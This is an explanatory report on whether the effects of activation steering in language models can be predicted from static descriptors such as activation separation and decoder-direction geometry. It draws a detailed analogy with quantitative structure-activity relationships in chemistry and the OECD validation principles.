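# Predicting the effects of activation steering from static properties of a model's representations

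## What would it mean to predict a steering effect before steering?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden activations, the numbers that the network computes between the input text and the next word. This can make the model refuse more requests, flatter the user less, or write more tersely. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). But it is erratic, and may work well for one behaviour and do almost nothing for another. Researchers usually find out whether a vector works by steering with it and checking the output. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to replace part of this trial and error by predicting the effect from quantities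 measured on the model before steering.

### The residual stream and the steering equation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an output from a linear projection of the stream and adds that output back to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A final step converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. The stream has hundreds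 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can add a vector of her own in the same way that a layer does. What goes into the stream also stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so one addition at one layer can affect everything downstream. The steering equation is short:

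h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. The model continues its computation from h' instead of h. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unsteered.

### Where the vector comes from

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. A question about corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. The researchers run the model twice on the same question, once with the letter A appended and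 once with B, and record the activation at the position of the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all the questions:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

where n is the number of questions, x is a question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a(·) is the activation at the chosen layer. Since the two prompts in a pair differ only in the last letter, most of what is irrelevant to the behaviour should cancel. This is the difference-of-means vector.

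In Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the recipe shifted corrigibility in both directions but did not increase sycophancy. With the corrigibility vector at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. With the sycophancy vector at the same strengths, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction made that answer slightly less likely. Nothing in the recipe distinguishes the two cases before steering.

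Linear probes are another source of steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and converts it into a probability that the text has some property, such as being a refusal. Researchers mostly use probes to test whether a model's activations carry a piece of information, but a probe's weights also form a direction in the residual stream, which can be added like any other steering vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with probes trained on 50 texts with a given concept and 50 without it. A probe that detects a concept well may not steer it well, because activations can differ along a direction even if later layers don't respond to changes along it.

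Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply vectors in bulk. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder rewrites an activation h as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the basic equations:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

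ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The W and b terms are weights and biases that the SAE learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the β term penalises large or numerous entries in z, which keeps z sparse. Each position in z is a feature, and many features match a recognisable concept. Each feature's row of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction when active.

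To steer with a feature, one adds its decoder direction to the stream, so v in the steering equation is a row of W_dec. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a variant called clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. The two operations can have opposite effects, because clamping a feature to 5 raises it where it was 0 and lowers it where it was 8, while addition always pushes it in the same direction. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition for this reason.

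An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, and nobody can try them all by hand.

### Measuring steerability

To predict how well a vector steers, we need a way to measure it. Later work most often uses the measure that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They also use questions with two answers. For each question, they take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtract the logit of the other answer, so a positive difference means the model favours the behaviour. They average this difference over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, then fit a line to the seven averages by least squares. Steerability is the slope of that line.

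A small example shows the calculation. Suppose that the mean logit difference is −0.5 at strength −1, 0.2 at strength 0 and 1.1 at strength 1. The strengths average to zero, so the least-squares slope is the sum of each strength times its logit difference, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

slope = [(−1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.2) + (1)(1.1)] / [(−1)² + 0² + 1²] = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8

Each unit of strength adds about 0.8 to the logit difference. For a single question with these three values, and counting only the two answers, the probability of the target answer would rise from 38% to 55% and then to 75%. A slope of zero would mean that the vector has no effect on average, and a negative slope would mean that it lowers the logit difference. The slope doesn't measure the starting level, so a model that already shows a behaviour almost always can have a high or a low steerability for it.

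An average slope can also hide differences between questions. If half the questions had a slope of 2.0 and the other half −0.4, the mean would again be 0.8, even though steering would push half the answers the wrong way.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) keeps Tan's slope and applies it to six newer models. Other studies define steerability differently, and their results do not translate directly into slopes. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counts both the size of the effect and the share of questions on which it has the wrong sign as part of steerability. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) defines the steerability of an SAE feature as the smallest steering strength that raises a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.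 A low number therefore means the feature is easy to steer, the reverse of the slope.

### What made a forecast desirable

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages over a handful of behaviours, but Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about personas, opinions and attitudes relevant to AI risk, and tested the vectors on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Steerability varied widely both between and within datasets, and some behaviours hardly changed. On several datasets, almost half the questions were what they call anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector made the target answer less likely. Braun and colleagues later found the same pattern on 36 such datasets with the Llama model. About a third of all their test samples were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

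Part of the variation had a trivial cause, which was the letter or word that stood for the target answer. Tan's group had randomised the letters so that the vectors could not simply encode "say A". Even so, some datasets were easier to steer when the target answer was A and others when it was B, and a similar bias appeared between "yes" and "no". Further balancing would not help, since the data were already balanced. A good part of the difference between questions remained unexplained even after the group had accounted for letter and wording, and a forecaster cannot use a single number for a dataset to predict which of its questions will respond to steering.

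Datasets that were more steerable in one model tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the two orderings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated). Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This suggests that the successes and failures have a stable cause, which a measurement on the data might detect before steering. It also suggests a simple alternative to any geometric predictor, which is to look up how well the same dataset steered another model.

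The paper also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompts changed. It extracted a vector under a neutral system prompt (the standing instruction that tells a chat model how to behave) and applied it where the system prompt or the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset on whether the model believes humans are watching it, for instance, the new prompts stated that the model was or was not being watched. Datasets that were steerable under the original prompt tended to remain so under the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and for several concepts a modest change of prompt made the vector fail.

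Tan and colleagues made an early attempt to predict steering effects from the unsteered model. They compared how strongly the model favoured the behaviour under two prompts, and found that vectors transferred better between prompts where this tendency was similar. The relation was weak. The rank correlation between the gap in tendency and the success of the transfer was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The relation is also a problem in practice, because people most want steering for behaviour that a model does not normally show.

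All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice answers. Tan and colleagues defend the format by citing earlier findings that a model's choice between two options generally agrees with its free text, but the format cannot show whether free text stays fluent under steering.

### The search that a forecast would shorten

Without a forecast, a researcher has to search over layers and strengths. Panickssery and colleagues first steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1, measured the effect on 50 held-out questions, and picked the layer with the largest effect. They then tried a range of strengths at that layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the layer search alone takes 3,200 short runs for each behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layer before tuning the strength can miss a good layer, because the first search uses the same two strengths at every layer and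 different layers may work best at different strengths.

Steering runs take little compute when the model outputs only one letter, but more when it has to write full answers. Khan and colleagues' protocol uses eight non-zero strengths and 100 prompts per feature, so testing 100 SAE features takes 80,000 completions at a single layer of a single model. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths for each of their difference-of-means vectors, and their full dataset holds 1.4 million steered answers. For every combination of model and method, fewer than a quarter of the answers succeeded.

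Steering hard doesn't remove the need to search for a suitable strength. Panickssery's group found that large strengths degraded the text. In tests by Fan's group, the share of successful answers rose with strength as more answers included the concept, then fell as more stopped making sense. The useful range differed between concepts and, less strongly, between prompts. It also differed between methods. On two of the three models, vectors from probes needed strengths roughly twenty times larger than difference-of-means vectors did. A strength that works in one study is therefore a poor guide to the strength needed in another.

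### Predictors and what they cost

A static descriptor is a number computed from a model's weights, or from its activations on ordinary text, without running the intervention. The endpoint is the measured outcome to be predicted, such as the slope defined above. To predict the endpoint from a descriptor, one must first steer some cases, measure their endpoints, and learn how the descriptor relates to the endpoint. That relationship can then be used to predict the endpoint for new cases without steering them.

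Predictors differ in what they require at the moment of forecasting.

The measures that take the least compute need only the weights. Khan's group computes, for each SAE feature, the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours among the other decoder directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Because the calculation uses no text, it cannot reflect how often a feature is active or in what contexts.

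Other predictors need activations from the unsteered model. Bhattarai and Alhanai measure how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer are, relative to their spread. Building a difference-of-means vector already requires these activations, so computing this measure takes almost no extra work. Duan combines predictors computed from the weights with activation statistics, such as how often a feature fires over 2,048 passages of Wikipedia text.

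A third group of predictors needs at least a brief steered run. Fan and colleagues let the steered model generate its first few tokens, compare its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same tokens, and use the comparison to predict whether the full answer will succeed. This takes far less computation than generating and judging the whole answer, and it uses information about the particular prompt and steering strength. But its inputs come from a short trial of the intervention, so they are not static descriptors.

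In practice, a test of static descriptors can still depend on intervention. Before testing their weight-based descriptors, Khan's group discarded features that failed to shift the model's output when clamped, so selecting the features required intervening on the model.

### Four things to forecast

"Will steering work?" covers at least four forecasts, and each has its own endpoint.

One thing to predict is whether a behaviour can be steered at all. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours and kept those that reliably moved their own behaviour in the intended direction. In two models 52 passed, and in a third 47 did. A forecaster who always answered "yes" would have been right for 70% to 78% of the behaviours, so a useful predictor has to do better than that.

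Another forecast concerns which layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from an earlier layer to see which tokens they already make likely. Reusing the layer that worked for other behaviours is a strong baseline, because the best layer changes little from one behaviour to the next. Panickssery's group found it at or next to layer 13 in the 7B Llama model, and Tan's group used layer 13 in the same model for all 40 datasets. When Tan's group repeated the search on the datasets that steered worst, the best layer was the same for almost all of them. A layer forecast is therefore useful mainly for a new model, or for a behaviour whose best layer differs from the usual one.

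The required strength is a separate quantity to predict. Khan's endpoint is the smallest strength that produces a fixed amount of effect, which marks the lower end of the useful range. It doesn't give the upper end, where the text becomes incoherent, and choosing α requires both. Some features never reach the threshold at any strength tested, so the experimenter knows only that their required strength, if one exists, exceeds the largest value tried.

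The last kind of outcome is side effects, the changes that steering causes in anything other than its target. Ong and colleagues measure a slope for every pair of steered and observed behaviours, much as Tan's group does for the intended effect. For each model, they generated about 128,000 answers and had a second model score each one on all 67 behaviours, which produced more than eight million scores. Duan instead counts how many SAE features at a later layer change when one feature is steered, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that well-separated activations might come with both stronger steering and worse fluency or worse performance on other tasks, but they did not test this.

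Chemists have faced a similar problem for decades. A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) is a statistical model that predicts a molecule's activity from descriptors of its structure, and chemists have long documented how such models overfit and fail on new molecules. The comparison with steering is this report's own, and it serves here as a standard for judging the steering studies.

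## How does chemistry predict activity from structure?

To build a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR), chemists start with molecules whose activity they have already measured. They compute descriptors for each molecule, such as its size or how readily it dissolves in fat, and fit a function that relates the descriptors to the activity. They then apply the function to untested molecules. The method assumes that similar structures tend to behave similarly. Regulators want such estimates because they have tens of thousands of chemicals to assess and too few resources to test them all, according to the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) publishes the guidelines that its member countries use for testing chemicals.

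### The Hansch equation

Corwin Hansch and Toshio Fujita published a founding equation of the field in 1964. It applies to families of molecules that share a core and differ only in their substituents, the atoms or small groups attached to the core in place of hydrogen:

log(1/C) = aπ + bσ + cEₛ + constant

C is the molar concentration that produces a fixed biological response. A potent molecule needs only a low concentration, so chemists use 1/C to make larger numbers mean greater activity. The other terms describe the substituent:

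- π measures how far the substituent shifts the molecule's preference from water towards fat. Chemists shake the molecule with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and divide its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. This ratio is the partition coefficient P. Then π = log(P_X/P_H), where X marks the molecule with the substituent and H the one with hydrogen.
- σ measures how strongly the substituent draws electrons away from the core. Louis Hammett defined it in the 1930s from the acidity of benzoic acid, as σ = log(K_X/K_H), where K is the acid's ionisation constant. A positive value means that the substituent withdraws electrons.
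- Eₛ is a measure of how much the substituent's bulk gets in the way of a reaction.
- a, b, c and the constant are numbers that chemists fit to the measured activities by least squares.

The values of π and σ come from experiments on octanol and benzoic acid, not on living organisms. A chemist can look up these values for a substituent and predict the molecule's activity before making it.

A straight line in π was not enough. Hansch (1969), in *A Quantitative Approach to Biochemical Structure-Activity Relationships*, recalls that he obtained a generally useful equation only after he allowed activity to rise and then fall with log P:

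log(1/C) = −k₁(log P)² + k₂ log P + k₃σ + k₄

When k₁ and k₂ are positive, activity peaks at log P = k₂/(2k₁). Hansch explained the peak by how easily a drug reaches its target. A molecule that dissolves much better in water than in fat cannot easily cross fatty membranes, and one that dissolves much better in fat gets stuck in the first fatty material it reaches. Drug chemists had already seen activity decline in this way as they lengthened a carbon chain. When the drug can reach its target easily, a straight-line relationship between log P and activity can be enough. For 51 compounds that anaesthetise tadpoles swimming in a solution of the drug, log P alone accounted for about 94% of the variance in log(1/C).

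### The Free-Wilson model

Free and Wilson proposed a different model in the same year, one that needs no measured properties at all. It assigns a fixed contribution to each substituent at each position:

log(1/C) = μ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if substituent i is at position j and 0 otherwise, aᵢⱼ is its fitted contribution, and μ is the fitted value for the molecule with hydrogen at every position. The chemist doesn't need a theory of why a substituent matters, but must assume that the contributions add.

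The effect of changing one part of a molecule can depend on its other parts, so adding up a fixed contribution for each part doesn't always predict activity. Kubinyi's lecture slides, *QSAR*, give an example from molecules that bind to a receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. Replacing a phenyl ring with a cyclohexyl ring raised the logarithm of the binding strength by 1.16 when the neighbouring ring was phenyl, but lowered it by 0.57 when the neighbouring ring was cyclohexyl, so no single contribution for the cyclohexyl ring can fit both results.

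### A worked prediction

Kubinyi also fits both models to the same 22 molecules, which counteract adrenaline. Each has a benzene ring with two positions, called meta and para, that carry hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine or a methyl group. The Hansch fit is

log(1/C) = 1.151π − 1.464σ⁺ + 7.817

where σ⁺ is a variant of σ, and the π and σ⁺ values of the two substituents simply add up.

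None of the 22 molecules has iodine at the meta position and methyl at the para position, so this combination makes a genuine prediction. The π values are 1.15 for iodine and 0.52 for methyl, which sum to 1.67. The σ⁺ values are 0.36 and −0.31, which sum to 0.05. The Hansch equation then gives

log(1/C) = 1.151 × 1.67 − 1.464 × 0.05 + 7.817 ≈ 9.67

In the Free-Wilson fit, μ is 7.821, meta-iodine contributes 0.579 and para-methyl contributes 1.256:

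log(1/C) = 7.821 + 0.579 + 1.256 ≈ 9.66

The molecule with hydrogen at both positions has a measured value of 7.46. On either forecast, the new molecule should produce the same effect as this one at less than a hundredth of the concentration.

The two models' close agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it appears, because both were fitted to the same 22 measurements. Only one molecule has iodine at the meta position, so the Free-Wilson contribution for meta-iodine depends on a single measurement. Its 95% confidence interval is ±0.50, compared with ±0.27 for meta-bromine, which occurs in five molecules. The forecast also exceeds the highest activity in the set, 9.52.

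The Free-Wilson model has 11 fitted numbers and the Hansch equation has three. The extra eight raise the correlation between fitted and measured values from 0.945 to 0.969, but the standard deviation of the errors, which takes the number of fitted terms into account, hardly changes (from 0.196 to 0.194). The Hansch equation can also predict the effect of a substituent that appears in none of the 22 molecules, as long as someone has measured its π and σ⁺. The Free-Wilson model can't, because it has no fitted contribution for that substituent.

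### Descriptors and how chemists choose them

Physicochemical descriptors, such as log P, are properties that chemists can measure on the molecule itself or estimate from its structure. According to the OECD guidance, log P is the most common choice, but it fails when the organism breaks the chemical down quickly or when the chemical acts through a specific mechanism. Quantum-chemical calculations give other properties, such as how easily a molecule gives up an electron.

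Structural fragment descriptors record whether a molecule contains a given group, as in the Free-Wilson model. A fingerprint is a longer version, a string of ones and zeros that each mark whether some fragment or arrangement of atoms is present. These descriptors are quick to compute for large databases, but a model cannot reliably predict the effect of a fragment that was missing from its data. Connectivity indices, which are numbers computed from the pattern of bonds, are just as quick to compute, but it is often hard to tell what physical property a given index represents.

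Three-dimensional descriptors take account of shape. In the usual method, which Cramer introduced in 1988, a chemist lines up the molecules and computes the forces that each would exert on a probe at many points around it. This yields far more descriptors than there are molecules. The result also depends on how the chemist lines up the molecules and which shape she chooses for a flexible molecule.

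Chemists have hundreds of descriptors to choose from, and one criterion for choosing is relevance to the mechanism. In a 1977 study of molecules that bind to the enzyme papain, Hansch and colleagues found a positive coefficient for σ, meaning that electron-withdrawing substituents strengthened binding. This made chemical sense because papain binds these molecules through an electron-rich sulphur group.

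Another problem is redundancy among descriptors. If two descriptors rise and fall together across the molecules, a regression cannot separate their effects, and their coefficients become unstable. In the papain data, the bulk of a substituent at one position was uncorrelated with its preference for fat, so Hansch's group could conclude that its bulk mattered there rather than its preference for fat.

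Chemists also have to keep the number of descriptors small relative to the number of molecules. Kubinyi shows a published equation for antitumour activity with six descriptor terms and a constant, fitted to eight molecules. Its correlation is 0.991, but seven fitted numbers can closely reproduce eight measurements even if the descriptors have nothing to do with activity. He also lists toxicity equations fitted to two chemicals with an R² of 1.0, which any line through two points achieves. Hansch called such equations "statistical unicorns". A short equation can also mislead if its author picked the descriptors from a long list, since some will correlate with the activity by chance.

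### The OECD principles

In November 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a QSAR when a regulator considers it. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* list them with short explanations:

1. A defined endpoint. Modellers should state which effect they predict and which experiment measures it, because different protocols can give different values for what looks like the same effect.
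2. An unambiguous algorithm. Other people need to know how the model turns a structure into a prediction, or they cannot check its performance. Sellers of commercial models often withhold this.
3. A defined domain of applicability. Modellers should state the kinds of structure, property and mechanism for which the predictions are reliable.
4. Appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity. Fit concerns the molecules that went into the model, and robustness concerns how much the model changes when its builders remove some of them and refit. Predictivity concerns molecules that played no part in building it, and so requires external validation.
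5. A mechanistic interpretation, if possible. Modellers should consider why the descriptors might affect the endpoint, and write the answer down. A model without an explanation can still be useful.

The OECD guidance of 2007 discusses each principle, and its discussion of endpoints covers how well a test measures potency as well as how the endpoint is labelled. In tests on fish, a chemical's concentration in the blood soon reaches a steady ratio to its concentration in the water, so results are comparable across chemicals. In tests where mammals swallow the chemical, the amount that takes effect varies between chemicals, so the test may capture nearly all of one chemical's lethal potency and only 10% of another's. A model fitted to the mammal data therefore partly predicts how much of each chemical's potency the test captures.

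The qualifier "if possible" also has a practical basis. One equation fits the mutagenicity of 88 aromatic amines (chemicals related to aniline) with a correlation of 0.898, using three calculated properties and a marker for molecules with three or more fused rings. The chemists who built it could explain why molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water and lose electrons easily were more mutagenic. They had no simple explanation for the effect of the third property, how readily a molecule accepts an electron, but they kept it in the equation.

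These principles are for judging the model as a whole. Regulators later found that a valid model can still produce predictions they should not accept, so the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds four principles for judging a single prediction: the input should be correct, the substance should be within the model's applicability domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the outcome should suit the regulatory purpose. A prediction can meet the first three but not the fourth. For example, if a rule depends on whether a chemical's solubility is above or below 0.10 mg/L, an uncertain prediction of 0.09 mg/L doesn't establish which it is.

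The framework turns both sets of principles into checklists. For each prediction, assessors rate the uncertainty of every item as low, medium or high. They judge reliability by how well the model predicted known results for similar substances, preferably ones outside its training data. They also give more weight to agreement between predictions when the models differ in data, methods or descriptors. By that standard, the two forecasts of about 9.7 above support each other only partly, because they use different methods but the same data.

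Assessors should also check for data leakage, in which information from the test molecules influences how the model is built or selected and makes the model look more predictive than it is. The experts who drafted the framework did not settle how to measure external predictivity because they found no scientific consensus on it. The second edition of the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, from 2024, adds a standard format for reporting a result that combines several predictions.

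### From molecules to steering vectors

The elements of a QSAR have fairly direct counterparts in steering, listed in the table below. A single preprint search for steering and QSAR together returned five steering papers, and none of the retrieved passages mentioned QSAR. The search did not cover full texts, so a citation may exist.

| QSAR | Steering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Steering vector or SAE feature | A difference-of-means vector for one of the 36 datasets that Braun and colleagues used |
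| Organism or enzyme | Language model | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| Dose | Steering strength | α |
| Activity | Change in the target behaviour | Slope of the logit difference against α |
| Molecular descriptor | Static descriptor | Separation between the activations for the two kinds of answer |
| Test protocol | Prompts, answer format and scoring | Multiple-choice questions with two answers |
| Harm to other organs | Side effect | A vector for one behaviour that also changes another |

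Hansch's measure of activity, C, is the dose that produces a fixed response. The closest match in steering is Khan and colleagues' threshold strength. Tan and colleagues' slope instead measures response per unit of dose. If the response is not linear in dose, the threshold and the slope may rank vectors differently.

Dose also depends on the vector's length, because doubling the length at a fixed α doubles the change to the activation. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) removes this ambiguity by scaling every vector to length 1. The paper also gives several methods for extracting a vector from the same labelled activations, so one concept can yield several "molecules", each with its own descriptors and possibly its own activity.

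The equation that predicts a drug's activity can differ between organisms. Kubinyi gives separate equations for relatives of the antibiotic trimethoprim, which block the same enzyme in two species of bacteria. The equations include substituents at different positions, and the best value of π is 0.25 for the enzyme from *Escherichia coli* and 1.05 for the one from *Lactobacillus casei*. By analogy, coefficients fitted on one language model may be wrong for another, even if the same descriptors matter in both.

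### Where the comparison breaks

A classical QSAR describes only the molecule, and the organism's influence is captured in the fitted coefficients. A steering researcher can read every weight of the model and record every activation, so she can compute descriptors of how a vector relates to the model it steers, for instance with the logit lens. She also places the vector directly at the chosen layer, so steering has no equivalent of the passage through membranes that Hansch's parabola accounts for. Both differences should make steering easier to predict than drug action. The computation in the later layers remains hard to predict because, although fully visible, it is too complicated to work out by inspection.

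Steering effects are also much easier to measure than chemical activity. Steering a model requires no animals or laboratory, and repeating a run with the same settings gives almost the same result, whereas the OECD accepts a deviation of 20% when one laboratory repeats its own biodegradation test. This ease weakens the case for prediction, since a forecast is worth having only if it saves more steering runs than it took to build. It also leaves less excuse for weak validation. A chemist with 22 molecules may have no practical way to test 100 more, but a researcher who has fitted a predictor to 36 behaviours can usually write questions for new behaviours and test steering on them.

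A molecule's structure is fixed before anyone tests it, but a steering vector is often not settled until after testing, because researchers may choose it by its effect. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers pick a final vector from candidates at different layers and token positions, often by looking for the strongest or most interpretable effect. Testing a descriptor only on the chosen vectors leaves out the candidates that failed, so the results give little evidence of whether the descriptor could have identified the chosen vectors without steering.

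A difference-of-means vector is also an estimate from a sample of examples. Braun uses 250 examples per vector by default. He tested how many a stable vector needs by comparing vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs of activations with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. The descriptors often come from the same examples as the vector, which can create a misleading correlation. Suppose some datasets contain many mislabelled examples. Mislabelling makes the two groups of activations overlap more, which lowers any measure of their separation. It also makes the difference between their means shorter and less accurate, which weakens steering. Separation would then correlate with steerability across datasets even if the two were unrelated in datasets with clean labels. Computing the descriptor on fresh examples would remove the sampling noise it shares with the vector, but fresh examples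 from the same dataset would be mislabelled just as often. SAE features are less exposed to this problem because their decoder directions are already fixed when a researcher chooses the prompts for a steering test.

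## Why might a model's internal geometry predict the effect of an intervention?

Hansch had reason to expect that how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water would matter, since a drug has to cross fatty membranes to reach its target. Calculus gives a similar reason to expect that a model's internal geometry can predict the effect of steering. If the change to the activation is small enough, its effect depends only on the steering vector and on how sensitive the behaviour is to each entry of the activation, and a researcher can compute both before steering.

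### The first-order argument

Let m(h) be a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. The layers after the steered one compute this score from the activation h. The gradient ∇m(h) lists how fast the score changes as each entry of h changes. Taylor's theorem gives

m(h + αv) − m(h) = α ∇m(h)·v + ½α² vᵀHv + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as h moves. When α is small, the first term dominates:

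m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α ∇m(h)·v

If this approximation were exact, the slope that Tan and colleagues call steerability would equal the average of ∇m(h)·v over the test questions. A static descriptor can therefore predict the effect of steering only to the extent that it tracks the gradient. The product ∇m(h)·v is itself a static descriptor, because the gradient can be computed from the unsteered model with one backward pass, the calculation used to find derivatives during training.

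Duan uses the same expansion to justify predictors of side effects. Steering an SAE feature changes a later feature by roughly α times the dot product of the later feature's gradient and the steered feature's decoder direction. Steering along a decoder direction that overlaps with many such gradients should therefore disturb many features. Duan uses stand-ins for these gradients, such as how crowded the neighbouring decoder directions are, and calls the approximations "motivational only".

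### What similarity and separation leave out

Two vectors with high cosine similarity can have different effects on the score, because cosine similarity doesn't take the gradient into account. Suppose that the activation has two entries and the gradient is (1, −5). The vector (1, 0) raises the score by 1 per unit of strength. The vector (0.98, 0.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, but changes the score by only 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 per unit.

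The distance between classes can also fail to predict an intervention's effect, because it measures how activations vary with the behaviour rather than how the behaviour responds to changes in the activations. Suppose that activations for formal and informal texts lie ten units apart along the first entry and vary by only one unit within each class, so the classes separate almost perfectly. If the gradient of the behaviour is (0, 3), adding the difference between the class means has no first-order effect, because the gradient is zero along the first entry.

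### Concepts as directions

The two would be related if models store and use concepts along the same directions. Much of the steering literature assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum

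h = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is how much of the concept is present. Texts that differ mainly in concept 1 have mean activations that differ mainly along f₁. If later layers also read concept 1 along f₁, the gradient of any behaviour that depends on it has a component along f₁ too. This second condition goes beyond the hypothesis, since a concept can have a direction that the behaviour of interest doesn't depend on.

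Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. If two of these directions, f₁ and f₂, have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 5f₁ to an activation also raises its projection onto f₂ by 0.5. The cosine similarity between two directions is therefore a plausible predictor of the side effects of steering along one of them.

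However, a network that computes with overlapping concepts may have to suppress such interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this by rotating activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measuring the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern called an activation plateau, but larger ones did. They then compared rotations towards single directions with rotations towards mixtures of two, fitting an exponent that equals 2 if mixtures leave the plateau as easily as single directions and exceeds 2 if mixtures need a larger rotation. In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent averaged 2.42 for difference-of-means directions, 2.28 for SAE decoder directions and 2.03 for random ones. The result for difference-of-means directions held in five other models.

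This gives some support for treating these directions as special, but the difference is small. At an exponent of 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general robustness rather than error correction.

Plateaus make first-order forecasts less reliable. A gradient measured on a plateau understates the effect of a push that leaves it, and a small overlap between two directions may cause no side effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in early-layer activations, with output changing little inside a region and sharply at its boundary. But in *Chaos in reason* (2026), perturbations around a single token grew almost exactly in proportion to their initial size, with a fitted exponent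 of 0.993, where 1 means strict proportionality. The experiments perturb activations differently, so it is unclear which result to expect at a given steering site.

### What happens as the strength grows

Even where small pushes have proportional effects, large ones may not. For example, m(h) = tanh(w·h) is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Its gradient is (1 − tanh²(w·h))w, which equals w when w·h = 0. If w·v = 0.5, then at strength 1 from this starting point, the first-order forecast is 0.5 and the true change is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46. At strength 5, the forecast is 2.5 but the true change is about 0.99, because the score starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1.

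Based on the gradient, a second vector with w·v = 1 should have twice the effect of the first. At strength 5, however, its true effect is 0.9999, compared with 0.987 for the first, and measurement noise could easily hide that difference. A descriptor may therefore rank vectors correctly at low strength but show no correlation with their effects at high strength.

The effect also depends on the starting activation h. The gradient is about fourteen times smaller when w·h is 2 than when it is 0. This is one reason the same vector can work on one prompt and have little effect on another, and it can't be detected from v and w alone.

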